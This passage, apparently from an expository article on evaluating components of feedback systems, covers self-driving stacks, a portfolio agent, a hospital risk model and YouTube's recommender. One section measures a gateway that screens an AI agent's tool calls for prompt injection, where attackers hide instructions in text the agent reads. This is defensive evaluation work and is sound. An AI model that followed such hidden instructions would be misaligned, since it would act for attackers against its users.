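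They also suggest that small delays compound. A car that drives slightly too slowly loses little in four seconds, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, wait for the next one and eventually run out of time. This is plausible, but the correlations do not test it. The systems differ in sensors, networks and training data as well as planning, so the comparison cannot show that raising one planner's progress score would improve its driving.

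### Swapping modules in both directions

Oracle replacement avoids this problem by changing one module and keeping the rest. Zhang, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* to study the system that won the map track of the 2023 CARLA challenge. They built a privileged agent, which receives perfect perception and tracking from the simulator, and compared it with the submitted agent, which relies on its own sensors. They then put sensor-based modules into the privileged agent and privileged modules into the sensor-based one. All results are averages over 20 routes.

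| Agent | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged agent | 27.25 | 87.1% |
| with sensor-based localisation | 24.69 | 83.1% |
| with sensor-based sign detection | 24.69 | 83.1% |
| with its own object tracking | 11.84 | 82.0% |
| with objects visible only within 32 metres | 7.76 | 76.2% |
| Sensor-based agent | 1.99 | 39.0% |
| with perfect localisation | 1.46 | 35.6% |
| with perfect sign detection | 6.17 | 30.7% |
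| without map-based correction of detections | 2.45 | 8.6% |

Limiting the privileged agent's view to 32 metres, the range of the real laser-based detector, caused the largest loss, 19.49 points. Vehicle collisions per route rose from 1.72 to 3.88, mostly where the car needed to see fast traffic early. The tracking change caused a loss of 15.41 points because the tracker handled pedestrians badly. Together, these losses exceed the 25.26-point gap between the two agents, so they cannot be shares of that gap.

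Sign detection, which includes traffic lights, shows that the two directions of replacement can give different results. Replacing the perfect version with the sensor-based one lowered the privileged agent's score by 2.56 points, or about 9%. The opposite change added 4.18 points to the sensor-based agent's score, roughly tripling it. Because the score multiplies penalties, the same improvement would add different numbers of points for the two agents but should raise their scores by similar ratios. Here, perfect detection multiplied the privileged agent's score by 1.1 and the sensor-based agent's by 3.1.

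One likely reason is that the agents meet different situations. In bad weather, the sign detector sometimes misclassified green lights as red, and the car waited until it ran out of time. How much this error hurts performance depends on which lights the car reaches and what else goes wrong along the way, and both differ between an agent that completes 87% of its route and one that completes 39%. In the earlier formula, the swap changes the same π but starts from a different d(x).

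The score is another reason, because the sensor-based agent completed less of its route with perfect sign detection, and shorter drives give it fewer chances to commit infractions. Vehicle collisions per route fell by 18% while the distance driven fell by 21%, so the drop in collisions may reflect less driving. But the number of red lights it ran fell by more than half, which suggests a real benefit.

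Removing the map-based correction shows the effect of distance more clearly. Without it, the car soon got stuck behind objects that weren't there and completed only 8.6% of its route, yet its driving score rose. An evaluator who read only that score would conclude that the correction was harmful. Zhang and colleagues explain the higher score with an example in which each infraction halves the score. A car that drives 10% of a route with one infraction scores 5, while one that drives 40% with four infractions scores 2.5. Their winning entry completed only 5.3% of the official routes.

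The measurements are also noisy. Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs, and they attribute the small changes from swapping localisation to randomness in the simulator. The rows for sensor-based localisation and sensor-based sign detection are identical in every figure, including twelve infraction counts, so one is probably a copying error, and the 2.56-point loss from sign detection may be wrong. The study also never gave the sensor-based agent perfect object detection or tracking, so the evidence on these modules, the most important ones, comes only from replacing perfect versions with sensor-based ones.

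A planner's score with perfect perception is also an upper limit only for that planner. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) describes such tests more broadly, as testing the upper limit of modular systems. On NAVSIM, a rule-based planner with perfect perception scores 89.1, according to Guo and colleagues, and four of the eight systems above score higher using their own sensors.

### A perfect module that only brakes

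Wang, Cheng and colleagues used oracle replacement to check what caused individual crashes. Their tool, MoDitector, searches for simulated collisions in which exactly one module made errors during the last half second before the crash. They reran each collision, replacing that module's outputs with correct ones from its first error in that window onward, and counted how often the car avoided the crash.

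| Module | Collisions found | Crash avoided | What replaced the module's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 55.3 | 89.2% | true positions of objects |
| Prediction | 75.3 | 89.3% | other vehicles' recorded paths |
| Planning | 71.7 | 100% | immediate braking |
| Control | 14.3 | 100% | immediate braking |

The counts are averages over three searches. Wang, Cheng and colleagues take the high rates as evidence that the tool identifies the responsible module accurately. This is reasonable for perception and prediction, because the replacement does the module's own job correctly. The planner may still act unsafely on correct information about other vehicles, so some of the failures (the remaining 11%) may be cases of masking.

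The perfect rates for planning and control are much weaker evidence. There is no single correct path or steering command, so the researchers made the car brake at once, which they considered the safest choice. But braking can prevent a crash whatever caused it. Suppose a detector misses a stopped car and the planner, responding correctly to its input, drives towards it. Replacing the planner's output with an emergency stop may still prevent the crash. A repaired run therefore shows that a different action would have helped, but the fault could be in any of the modules.

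A simple control would apply the same braking to the collisions that MoDitector attributed to perception and prediction. If the braking also prevented nearly all of those, the 100% rates would be weak evidence about the planner or the controller. A better replacement for the planner would be a strong planner that receives the same, possibly wrong, perception and prediction outputs.

The short window is another weakness. A detector might notice an oncoming vehicle too late and then track it perfectly for the last half second. The planner would have no safe path left. Its error score counts overlaps between the planned path and predicted positions, so the failure would be attributed to the planner.

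The repair rates are also limited to collisions that met the single-module criterion. When Wang, Cheng and colleagues ran two older search tools on the same driving system, 237 of the 363 collisions did not meet it, typically because several modules had made errors. Looking for one responsible module in such crashes may make little sense.

### The portfolio agent

*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) audits a portfolio agent in which every module's correct output is easier to define. The agent, which contains no language model, divides money among ten assets in a synthetic market that switches between three hidden regimes (bull, stagnation and crisis). It makes 69 monthly decisions in each run. A detector estimates the current regime from past returns, a generator produces 512 scenarios for the next period's returns, and an allocator uses those scenarios to choose the portfolio.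 A check between the generator and the allocator can reject a set of scenarios and request another. The loop is fairly weak because the agent's trades don't move prices, but each portfolio limits the next one through a cap on trading, and past losses adjust the check.

The loop result is the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its volatility. The detector missed many crises, but giving the generator the true regime instead of the detector's output changed the Sharpe ratio by only +0.041 ± 0.153 over 16 paired runs. Removing the cap on trading and generating eight times as many scenarios did not help either.

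Alzahrani next bypassed the generator and gave the allocator scenarios drawn from past returns in the true regime. The Sharpe ratio rose from 0.465 to 1.141 across ten paired runs. The generator had limited performance because it understated the difference in average returns between bull markets and crises. The true difference was 3.13 percentage points, but the generator reproduced only 0.90, or 29%. Simply resampling past returns from the same regime reproduced 101%.

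A simplified calculation shows how this hides the detector's value. Suppose the detector passes on a share d of the information about regimes and the generator keeps a share g of that, so the allocator receives d × g. With d = 0.5 and g = 0.29, the allocator receives 0.145. A perfect detector would raise this to 0.29, a gain of 0.145. If the generator were already perfect, the same improvement to the detector would add 0.5, more than three times as much. If the generator made no use of the regime, even a perfect detector would add nothing.

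If replacing a module with a perfect one raises the system's score, then improving that module can help even when the rest of the system stays the same. If the score does not change, the module may already have been good enough, its job may not matter, or a later module may have discarded the improvement. Alzahrani therefore records the detector's importance as unresolved. Testing a perfect detector together with a repaired generator could settle it, but Alzahrani did not run that combination.

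A null result may also come from limits on what the system is allowed to do. For example, a car that cannot change lanes will benefit little from seeing that the next lane is free. Alzahrani computed the value of perfect regime information for two idealised investors. One could only switch between two fixed portfolios and gained +0.07 ± 0.08. The other could hold a different portfolio in each regime and gained +0.28 ± 0.08 from the same information.

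How to interpret the bypass also depends on the allocator. Alzahrani suspected that the allocator gave too little weight to average returns, and tested this through controlled probing, giving it scenarios from a bull market and then from a crisis. The allocator shifted its portfolio strongly, and largely in the direction an ideal investor would choose. This rules out an unresponsive allocator as the reason for the null result.

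The bypass experiment gave every version of the agent the true regime, so it shows only that the generator was a bottleneck for an agent with a perfect detector. Replacing the generator might help much less with the real detector. Resampling also has an advantage in the synthetic market because returns within each regime always follow the same distribution, which may not be true of real markets.

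### Repairing a module by its own metric

Once a replacement has located a bottleneck, developers usually try to repair that module and check the repair with a metric specific to it. Alzahrani did this with the generator, measuring the share of the bull–crisis difference that it reproduced. Finer generation steps and more training examples from crises raised this share from 47% to 186%. (The 47% differs from the earlier 29% because Alzahrani trained the versions separately.) But the Sharpe ratio changed by only +0.075 ± 0.174 over six paired runs.

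Masking is an unlikely explanation this time, since the bypass had shown that the allocator could use better scenarios. The metric was misleading, because a developer who only wanted the share to rise would have counted 186% as a success. The correct share is 100%, so the generator now exaggerated the difference. Across the ten assets, the repair corrected the direction of the difference but overshot its size, and the overall error relative to the true difference grew from 0.82 to 1.18.

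The interval includes gains of up to about 0.25, so the repair may have helped. Repairing one output at a time can also understate what a full repair would achieve. Alzahrani measured a gain of 0.020 ± 0.206 from replacing only the generator's average returns with correct ones, 0.079 ± 0.066 from replacing only the scenarios, and 0.221 ± 0.160 from replacing both. However, six runs are too few to show that the two repairs reinforce each other.

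### Deleting a part or fixing its answer

Evaluators who have no perfect version of a module often remove it instead. Removal can be ambiguous, because they must decide what happens to the inputs the module would have handled. Alzahrani disabled the scenario check in two experiments, and the Sharpe ratio was 0.55 in one and 0.41 in the other, compared with 0.56 for the full agent. These differences may be due to chance, since there were only five runs each and results varied widely between runs.

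In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) measured how much the answer matters. They studied a gateway that screens an AI agent's tool calls for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The gateway's early stages settle the clear cases and send borderline inputs to a classifier. The gateway blocks any input that remains unresolved. On a benchmark of 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks, 7,453 reached the classifier.

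| Change to the classifier | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Deleted, with borderline inputs treated as allowed | 674 |
| Deleted, with borderline inputs left unresolved | 135 |
| Deleted, with the gateway's own fallback | 12 |
| Always answers "malicious" | 12 |
| Always answers "benign" | 140 |
| Fault in its text processing repaired | 55 |
| Replaced with a much stronger classifier | 16 |

Deleting the same classifier produced estimates that differ by a factor of 56. Treating the borderline inputs as allowed also took them out of the category that the gateway blocks by default, so most of the 674 changes came from the altered rule. Similarly, when Liu removed tool use from a language-model agent, the agent also lost the instruction for submitting an answer.

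*Substitution* keeps the module in place but makes it always give the same answer. The surrounding rules still apply, so the experiment isolates the effect of the answers. The two constant answers led to different decisions on 152 inputs, so no classifier in this position could change the decision on any others. All 152 were attacks, and always answering "malicious" blocks them all, so even a perfect classifier could not do better.

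This explains why better classifiers barely changed the system. The fault had made the original classifier rank inputs worse than chance. Repairing it produced a useful classifier, but 48 of the 55 decisions that changed became wrong. The repaired classifier answered "benign" more often, and the few inputs that the gateway released as a result were attacks. The stronger classifier changed 16 decisions in this position, compared with 1,015 in an earlier stage, where its scores determined which inputs counted as borderline.

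Deletion is not always so misleading. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also simulated a gateway built from public classifiers, in which 48% of the borderline inputs were attacks and the rules allowed many of them through. Deleting the classifier changed 1,288 or 2,253 decisions, depending on how deletion was defined, while replacing it with a constant answer changed 721 or 1,288, depending on the answer. The classifier's quality also mattered, as it made 519 more correct decisions than the better constant answer.

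The limit of 152 decisions depends on the prompts being fixed and on no decision affecting the next. In a running agent, blocking a tool call changes what the agent does afterwards, so two runs with the module fixed to different answers would soon have different inputs. Fixing a module's answer would still be cleaner than deleting the module, but the difference between the runs would include all the later effects of the changed decisions.

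## Hospital risk models: accuracy when doctors act on the prediction

Hospitals use risk models to predict which patients will develop a blood clot, go into septic shock or return soon after discharge. Doctors can often prevent such events, and hospitals usually install the models to help them do so. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, give the example of an alert that a patient's blood pressure will soon become dangerously low. Staff respond with fluids or drugs, and half an hour later the pressure is still normal. Either the alert was wrong or the treatment worked, and the patient's record looks the same in both cases.

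Many risk models rescore patients every day, so a model's outputs can change its later inputs. The outputs also change the outcomes used to grade them, which is a larger problem for evaluators. When a doctor acts on a flag, the score s for flagging that patient falls, even though the responses π in the earlier formula for R stay the same.

### How treatment hides a correct prediction

Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients would have a harmful event under usual care. The model flags 200 patients, of whom 80 would have the event. Doctors treat all 200, and the treatment prevents half of the 80 events.

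| | Without treatment of flagged patients | Measured in use |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 200 flagged patients | 80 | 40 |
| Events among the 800 other patients | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity (share of events that the model flagged) | 80% | 67% |
| Positive predictive value (share of flagged patients who have the event) | 40% | 20% |
| Negative predictive value (share of unflagged patients who don't) | 97.5% | 97.5% |

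(Sensitivity here is the medical term, unrelated to the control engineers' sensitivity factor.) The model has not changed, and a better treatment would make it look even worse. If the hospital withdrew the model because of these figures, 40 more patients in every thousand would have the event.

Retraining on the same records would build the error into the model. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women with high scores get aspirin, which lowers their rate of complications, so a model refitted to their outcomes would underestimate the risk for similar women.

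Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured how much treatment can distort a model's apparent accuracy. They took a published model with its patient records and simulated extra treatment for flagged patients. They tracked the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the event received a higher score than one who doesn't (0.5 is chance). As treatment became more common and more effective, the measured AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the predictions did not change. Treatment had prevented events among high-scoring patients, so most of the remaining events happened to patients with low scores.

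### Predictions that come true because someone acts on them

The opposite loop occurs when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor prognosis. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical hospital that gives ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The hospital's model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After the hospital retrains the model on such deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance for the next similar patient.

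Measured accuracy can even improve while patients are harmed, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a hospital that used to give radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer now gives it only to those with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. The hospital therefore withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, which respond better to it.

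Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. In the slow-growing group, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. The new policy reduces the total number of survivors from 100 to 80. It also widens the survival gap between the groups, which raises the model's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.71. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful policies that raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects.

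They also prove that if a model's predicted risks match observed event rates (calibration) both before and after deployment, the model either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect. The proofs cover a simple setting in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, but they show that a hospital can't take stable accuracy as a sign that a model is helping, or falling accuracy as a sign that it has got worse.

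### Correcting the measured accuracy

Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that works from the model's effect on the event rate. Let e be the share of all patients who have the event while the model is in use, m the share who have it without having been flagged, and a the share whom the model flags. Let E be the change in the event rate caused by the model, which is negative if the model prevents events. Without the model the event rate would be e − E, so

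sensitivity = 1 − m/(e − E)

positive predictive value = (e − E − m)/a.

If doctors respond only to flags, m needs no correction, and neither does the negative predictive value.

Nobody observes E directly. The researchers estimate it from the treatment:

E = (effect of treatment on patients treated now × share treated now) − (effect on patients treated before the model × share treated before).

Suppose that nobody in the example received the treatment before the hospital introduced the model. Doctors now treat 20% of patients and lower those patients' average risk from 40% to 20%, an effect of −0.2. This gives E = −0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04. With e = 0.06, m = 0.02 and a = 0.2, the corrected sensitivity is 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 80% and the corrected positive predictive value is (0.10 − 0.02)/0.2 = 40%.

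If doctors had already treated 5% of patients and now treated 25%, with the same effect, E would still be −0.04. The corrected figures therefore measure how well the model predicts events under the care patients received before the model was in use, which may include some treatment.

The equations also apply when a model's predictions lead doctors to withhold treatment. In the radiotherapy example, if death is the event and a fast-growing tumour is the flag, E is +0.1, and the correction lowers the positive predictive value from the measured 80% to the original 60%.

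Ansari and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated doctors, in 100 runs in which the doctors gave the alerts more and more weight. When the share of treated patients had risen by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity had a relative error of about 40%, and the measured positive predictive value had one of about 65%. The corrected values stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios, including one in which a second influence, such as a new lab test, also led doctors to treat more patients.

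### Where the correction can fail

The correction is only as accurate as the estimated treatment effect. If the hospital estimated that treatment lowered risk by 10 percentage points instead of 20, it would compute a sensitivity of 75% and a positive predictive value of 30%. With an estimate of 30 points, it would compute 83% and 50%. According to Ansari and colleagues, the error in the positive predictive value is the error in the treatment effect multiplied by the number of additional treatments per alert. In the example, every alert leads to one additional treatment, so the two errors are equal.

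They point out that this error should nearly disappear where treatment is rationed. An intensive care unit that is always full cannot admit more patients in response to a model's alerts, so the number of additional treatments is close to zero. However, they assume that the estimated treatment effect is equally wrong before and after deployment. That seems doubtful in a full unit, where the model mainly affects which patients get the beds. If doctors used to choose patients by bedside signs and now choose by the alert, the error in the estimated effect probably changes too.

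Estimating the effect from ordinary records also requires that no unrecorded factor influence both the treatment decision and the outcome. Doctors often treat a patient because of something they saw but did not write down, and no test on the records can rule this out. The simulations don't address this problem, because the simulated doctors gave no weight to information that only they could see. The close match in the results supports the algebra but is little evidence about whether a real hospital could estimate E accurately. Adding treatment to the risk model as another input has the same weakness. Treated patients are often sicker, so the model may estimate that treatment raises risk.

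The third assumption is that the model influences care only through its alerts. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software at Stanford that can also show risk scores in a column of the ordinary patient list, where a low score might reassure a doctor. Suppose doctors in the example stop treating some unflagged patients, and ten more of them have the event. The measured negative predictive value falls to 96.3%, and the "corrected" sensitivity and positive predictive value are 70% and 35%, even with a perfect estimate of E. In two of the four simulated scenarios, the absence of an alert made treatment less likely. Ansari and colleagues report accurate corrections there too, but they did not vary this influence separately.

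A hospital that doesn't know the treatment effect can still calculate upper and lower bounds on the model's sensitivity. If alerts can prevent events but never cause them, the number of flagged patients who would have had an event without an alert lies between the number who had one despite the alert and the total number flagged. In the example, this puts the sensitivity between 67% and 91%.

The same reasoning applies to a widely used alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The alert appeared in 7,183 visits, of which 2,253 involved sepsis. Another 3,180 sepsis cases had no alert, so the measured sensitivity over the whole hospital stay was 41.5%. Even if doctors had prevented sepsis in all the remaining visits with an alert, sensitivity would have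 been only 7,183/(7,183 + 3,180), or 69%, so successful treatment cannot explain most of the misses.

The lower limit of 41.5% is less certain. The study describes the cases without an alert as encounters "treated for sepsis". If the recorded outcome depends on treatment, an alert could add to the number of recorded cases by prompting doctors to treat, and the true sensitivity might be below the limit.

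Doctors' actions can also make a model look more accurate by giving it clues. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* tests for this by keeping only the predictions made before doctors placed certain orders. When the cutoff was the orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics, the AUROC fell slightly under one definition of sepsis and not at all under two others. When the cutoff was the first lactate test, the AUROC fell to 0.75 under one of those two. This check removes clues from the inputs, but the outcomes still reflect any treatment that followed.

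### Hiding the prediction

Instead of correcting the outcomes, a hospital can hide some or all of the predictions from doctors. In a *silent trial*, the model runs on live patients but nobody sees its output. Corbin and colleagues ran 12 models this way, each predicting the result of a laboratory test. The models' accuracy differed from estimates based on historical records, and the researchers recommend basing the final decision to deploy on the silent trial where possible. The predictions can't affect patients' outcomes during such a trial, but the trial ends when the hospital starts using the model, and later changes in patients or treatments can make its result out of date.

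*Random withholding* can continue after deployment. The hospital scores every patient but hides some scores at random, which supplies the outside variation needed to evaluate a controlled process. Walker, French and colleagues (2023) did this at a children's hospital in Nashville (*Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children*). Their model updated its estimate of each patient's blood clot risk daily. In the intervention group, a specialist reviewed flagged patients and advised their doctors on preventive drugs.

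| | Control group | Intervention group |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 8,710 | 8,717 |
| Flagged (risk of at least 2.5%) | 932 | 974 |
| Clots | 58 | 77 |
| Clots among flagged patients | 50 | 71 |
| Sensitivity | 86% | 92% |
| Positive predictive value | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| Received preventive drugs | 154 | 231 |

Walker and colleagues reported the model's accuracy only for the control group, because treatment could have changed outcomes in the intervention group. Measured accuracy was slightly higher in the intervention group, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Too few additional patients received preventive drugs to distort the measurement much. The specialists worked only on weekdays and recommended drugs for 287 of the 974 flagged patients, and the doctors followed the advice in 74 cases. The intervention group had 77 more patients on preventive drugs, or about 0.08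 per flagged patient. Assuming these patients had a clot risk of about 7%, even a drug that prevented every clot would have lowered the positive predictive value by only about 0.6 percentage points.

In the trial's control group, the model ranked patients by risk well, with an AUROC of 0.80. But the intervention did not reduce clots, and the difference between the groups (58 versus 77 clots) was not statistically significant. Doctors mostly declined the model's advice, so an evaluator who looked only at patient outcomes would have rejected an accurate model.

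Finally, the trial shows how misleading a treatment effect estimated from ordinary records can be. Among patients for whom the specialists recommended drugs, 9.5% of those who received them developed a clot, compared with 4.2% of those who did not. The drugs are meant to prevent clots, so it is more likely that doctors accepted the advice for the sicker patients than that the drugs caused harm, although with seven clots in one group and nine in the other, chance may also have played a part. After adjustment for predicted risk, the treated patients had 1.58 times the odds of a clot compared with flagged patients in the control group, but the 95% interval ran from 0.62 to 3.50, so a hospital could not be sure even of the sign of E.

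### Getting more from each patient

Using only untreated patients discards much of the data. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) studied a trial of 1,518 patients discharged from the University of Michigan's medical centre. The trial randomised follow-up phone calls instead of predictions, but the patients who got no call can serve as the untreated group. The hospital wanted to know whether a new model predicted readmission better than its existing index. An evaluator who used only the patients without calls would have needed a trial of more than 1,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

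Chen and colleagues cut this to 200 by including the treated patients and reweighting them to resemble people who would, or would not, have been readmitted without a call. The weights come from estimated risks and treatment effects, so bad estimates could produce unwarranted confidence. Nobody knows the true accuracy of the two readmission models, so the researchers also tested the method on data from 15,806 patients with urinary infections, where laboratory tests had shown the outcome under both of two antibiotics. Reweighting improved the ranking of models in samples of up to 1,000 of these patients, while averaging the models' accuracy on the treated and untreated groups made the ranking worse.

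A more common kind of reweighting uses each patient's probability of being treated and needs no trial. It fails if the hospital treats everyone above a fixed risk threshold, because there are no untreated high-risk patients to weight more heavily. But with a fixed threshold, researchers can instead compare patients just above it with those just below, who have nearly the same risk but receive different care. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) develops this approach for models that change over time.

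Because the comparison uses only patients near the threshold, it needs more patients than a randomised trial and measures the treatment effect only near the threshold. Suppose treatment halves every patient's risk and the threshold is a risk of 20%. The effect at the threshold is then 10 percentage points, but the average effect among the flagged patients in the example is 20 points. Using the smaller figure in the correction would again give the wrong answers of 75% and 30%.

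### The cost of withholding

Withholding predictions can harm patients. To estimate the positive predictive value in the example to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the hospital would have to withhold the model's predictions for about 370 flagged patients. About 74 of them would have an event that treatment would have prevented.

Randomly withholding flags tends to do the most harm in the hospitals where measured accuracy is most distorted, because both effects depend on how many events treatment prevents. In the example, treatment prevents 0.2 events per flagged patient, so withholding one flag causes 0.2 events on average, and the measured positive predictive value is off by the same 0.2. In the Nashville trial, withholding did little harm, but the uncorrected accuracy would also have been nearly right.

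A hospital can limit randomisation to flagged patients if care responds only to flags, because the others would be treated the same way in either group. *AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism*, a trial protocol, randomises only patients with a predicted clot risk of at least 3.6%. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that flagged patients whom doctors chose not to treat are no substitute for a randomised control group, since doctors may have had reasons to think those patients were at lower risk.

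*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of choosing which patients' scores to withhold. Choosing individuals at random gives the most representative data, but usually without their consent. Choosing whole hospitals or regions lets each doctor use everything available locally, but makes care unequal between places. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices but produces a biased sample, and consent would not justify exposing volunteers to serious harm. Walker and colleagues obtained a waiver of consent for their trial on the grounds that the risk was minimal and asking every patient was impractical.

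Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that withholding risk scores from some patients can be more ethical than giving scores to everyone, because it limits the harm to that group, whereas an outdated or wrongly retrained model gives everyone inaccurate scores. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the total cost for N patients need not grow faster than N^(2/3).

A simple case shows where this rate comes from. Suppose withholding scores harms each of n patients by one unit, and the new model's errors harm each of the N patients in proportion to its typical error, 1/√n. The total harm, n + N/√n, is smallest when n is proportional to N^(2/3). A hospital system with eight times as many patients would then need to withhold scores from only four times as many, so the share of patients without scores would halve.

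This argument is strongest for large health systems and for models that need regular updating, and much weaker for a single hospital with an effective treatment for a deadly condition. In that hospital, an evaluator can probably justify no more than a silent trial before deployment, followed by the correction with a treatment effect from a randomised trial of the treatment itself.

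## YouTube and X: separating the recommender from its users

A *recommender* is the software that selects and orders what a platform shows each user. Critics have blamed YouTube's recommender for drawing people into extreme politics, while others reply that those people were looking for extreme videos anyway. Viewing records can't settle the argument, because a view usually depends on both what the recommender offers and what the user chooses. The user's choices also become part of the history the recommender uses, and the recommended videos may change what the user wants to watch next.

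Suppose a user watches ten far-right videos in a month. The recommender may have offered 20 to a keen user who accepted half of them, or 100 to a choosy user who accepted a tenth. The viewing record is the same in both cases, but if a new recommender offered only ten such videos, the keen user would watch five and the choosy user one.

Recording what a system recommends helps separate its effect from its users' choices, but it isn't enough. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news app, compares recommendation lists with clicks and still makes no causal claim about the ranking. The app's logs don't cover everything a reader saw, and a click is only partial evidence of interest.

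### Real viewers and scripted accounts

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) explains why the two usual kinds of study don't settle how much effect the recommender itself has. One kind, the panel study, tracks what real people watch over many months. These studies have found that viewing of radical videos does not grow over time on average and correlates with similar viewing outside YouTube, which points towards users' own preferences. However, the panels don't record what YouTube offered, or what the same people would have watched without recommendations.

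In a *scripted-account audit*, researchers run accounts (often called sock puppets) that follow a fixed rule, such as always clicking the first recommendation, and record what the platform recommends. Such audits, a form of controlled probing, have found politically slanted recommendations. But the slant alone doesn't measure the recommender's effect on what people watch, because a similar person who ignored every recommendation might have watched videos that were just as slanted. The result also depends on the script, which may feed the recommender far more extreme videos than any real user watches.

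Audits also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier scripted-account studies after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. Repeating them took about nine person-months. The accounts' GDPR data (records available under European privacy law) suggested that TikTok's recommender may have ignored some of their explicit actions. If so, an audit could find no response to an action because the recommender had ignored it.

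### Four bots with the same history

Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two approaches. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users and ran four automated accounts, or bots, on each:

1. All four bots watched the same 60 videos from the history, so that YouTube had the same evidence about each of them.
2. One bot, the control, then watched the next 60 videos that the real user had watched.
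3. The other three watched 60 videos chosen by fixed rules. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar's top 30, and one took a random video from the homepage's top 15.

The researchers repeated this up to three times for each history, which gave 1,304 runs. They scored every video by the political leaning of its channel, with zero as the average, positive scores to the right and a standard deviation of 0.08. A score above 0.16 counted as far right. They then computed

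preference = average score of the control bot − average score of a rule-following bot.

A positive value means that the real user went on to watch videos further to the right than the recommendations alone would have supplied.

For users who watched mostly centrist videos, the difference was small, below 0.2 standard deviations in the preprint by Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023). It grew across three groups with increasingly heavy far-right viewing. In a regression, each far-right video among the first 60 widened the difference by 0.002 to 0.003, depending on the rule. Thirty such videos would therefore widen it by 0.06 to 0.09, or about one standard deviation. But the regressions explain only 3% to 7% of the variation, and the most extreme group contains just 17 histories.

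The researchers sorted users by their first 60 videos only. People picked for an extreme stretch of viewing tend to look more moderate afterwards, and sorting on all 120 videos would have hidden that and inflated the gap. The results were similar for far-left users, and when the bots subscribed to the channels that the most extreme users visited most.

A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's taste changes. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right user's history and then switched to a centrist user's. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from those for a centrist. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90. When the bots had watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the sidebar adjusted just as fast, but the homepage took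 longer.

### What the difference measures

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects users' own preferences and that recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect. The forgetting times are good evidence of how the recommender responds to its inputs, since the researchers chose those inputs and recorded the resulting recommendations. But the experiment doesn't provide enough evidence for the conclusion about users' preferences.

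One problem is that recommendations had already influenced the recorded users. Suppose a user's recorded videos average 0.20 and a rule-following bot's average 0.12, so the measured preference is 0.08. One user with this record might have watched the same videos even if YouTube had never recommended anything. Another might have averaged 0.10 without recommendations and reached 0.20 after years of following them. The experiment gives 0.08 for both, although recommendations raised the second user's average by 0.10 and didn't change the first's.

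The researchers acknowledge that preferences and recommendations influence each other, and part of their evidence bears on the objection. The gap did not grow over the 60 observed videos, and the panel studies found no general drift towards radical videos. This counts against a steady push, but an early push that had already taken effect would produce the same data. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn’t Radicalizing People*, Hosseinmardi is more cautious than the paper's conclusion, saying that users "may have viewed the same content, or worse" without recommendations.

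Recorded choices can also reflect what users believe about the algorithm. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports that people adapt their behaviour to influence what they see later. If someone skips a video to avoid getting more like it, the skip reflects how they expect the recommender to respond as well as their taste.

The rule-following bots raise a different problem, because nobody accepts every recommendation. Suppose 3 of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right. A bot that picks at random will watch one 10% of the time, but a user who looks for such videos can watch one every time. The sidebar would look moderate in the experiment even though it gives this user a constant supply. Hosseinmardi and colleagues deliberately removed the user's choice to isolate the effect of the recommendations. However, a recommender's effect may depend largely on how it interacts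 with a selective user, and bots without preferences can't be used to measure that. Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author, described the finding more narrowly in a thread quoted in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024). He said that people who followed the algorithm at random would probably watch less radical content than they do now.

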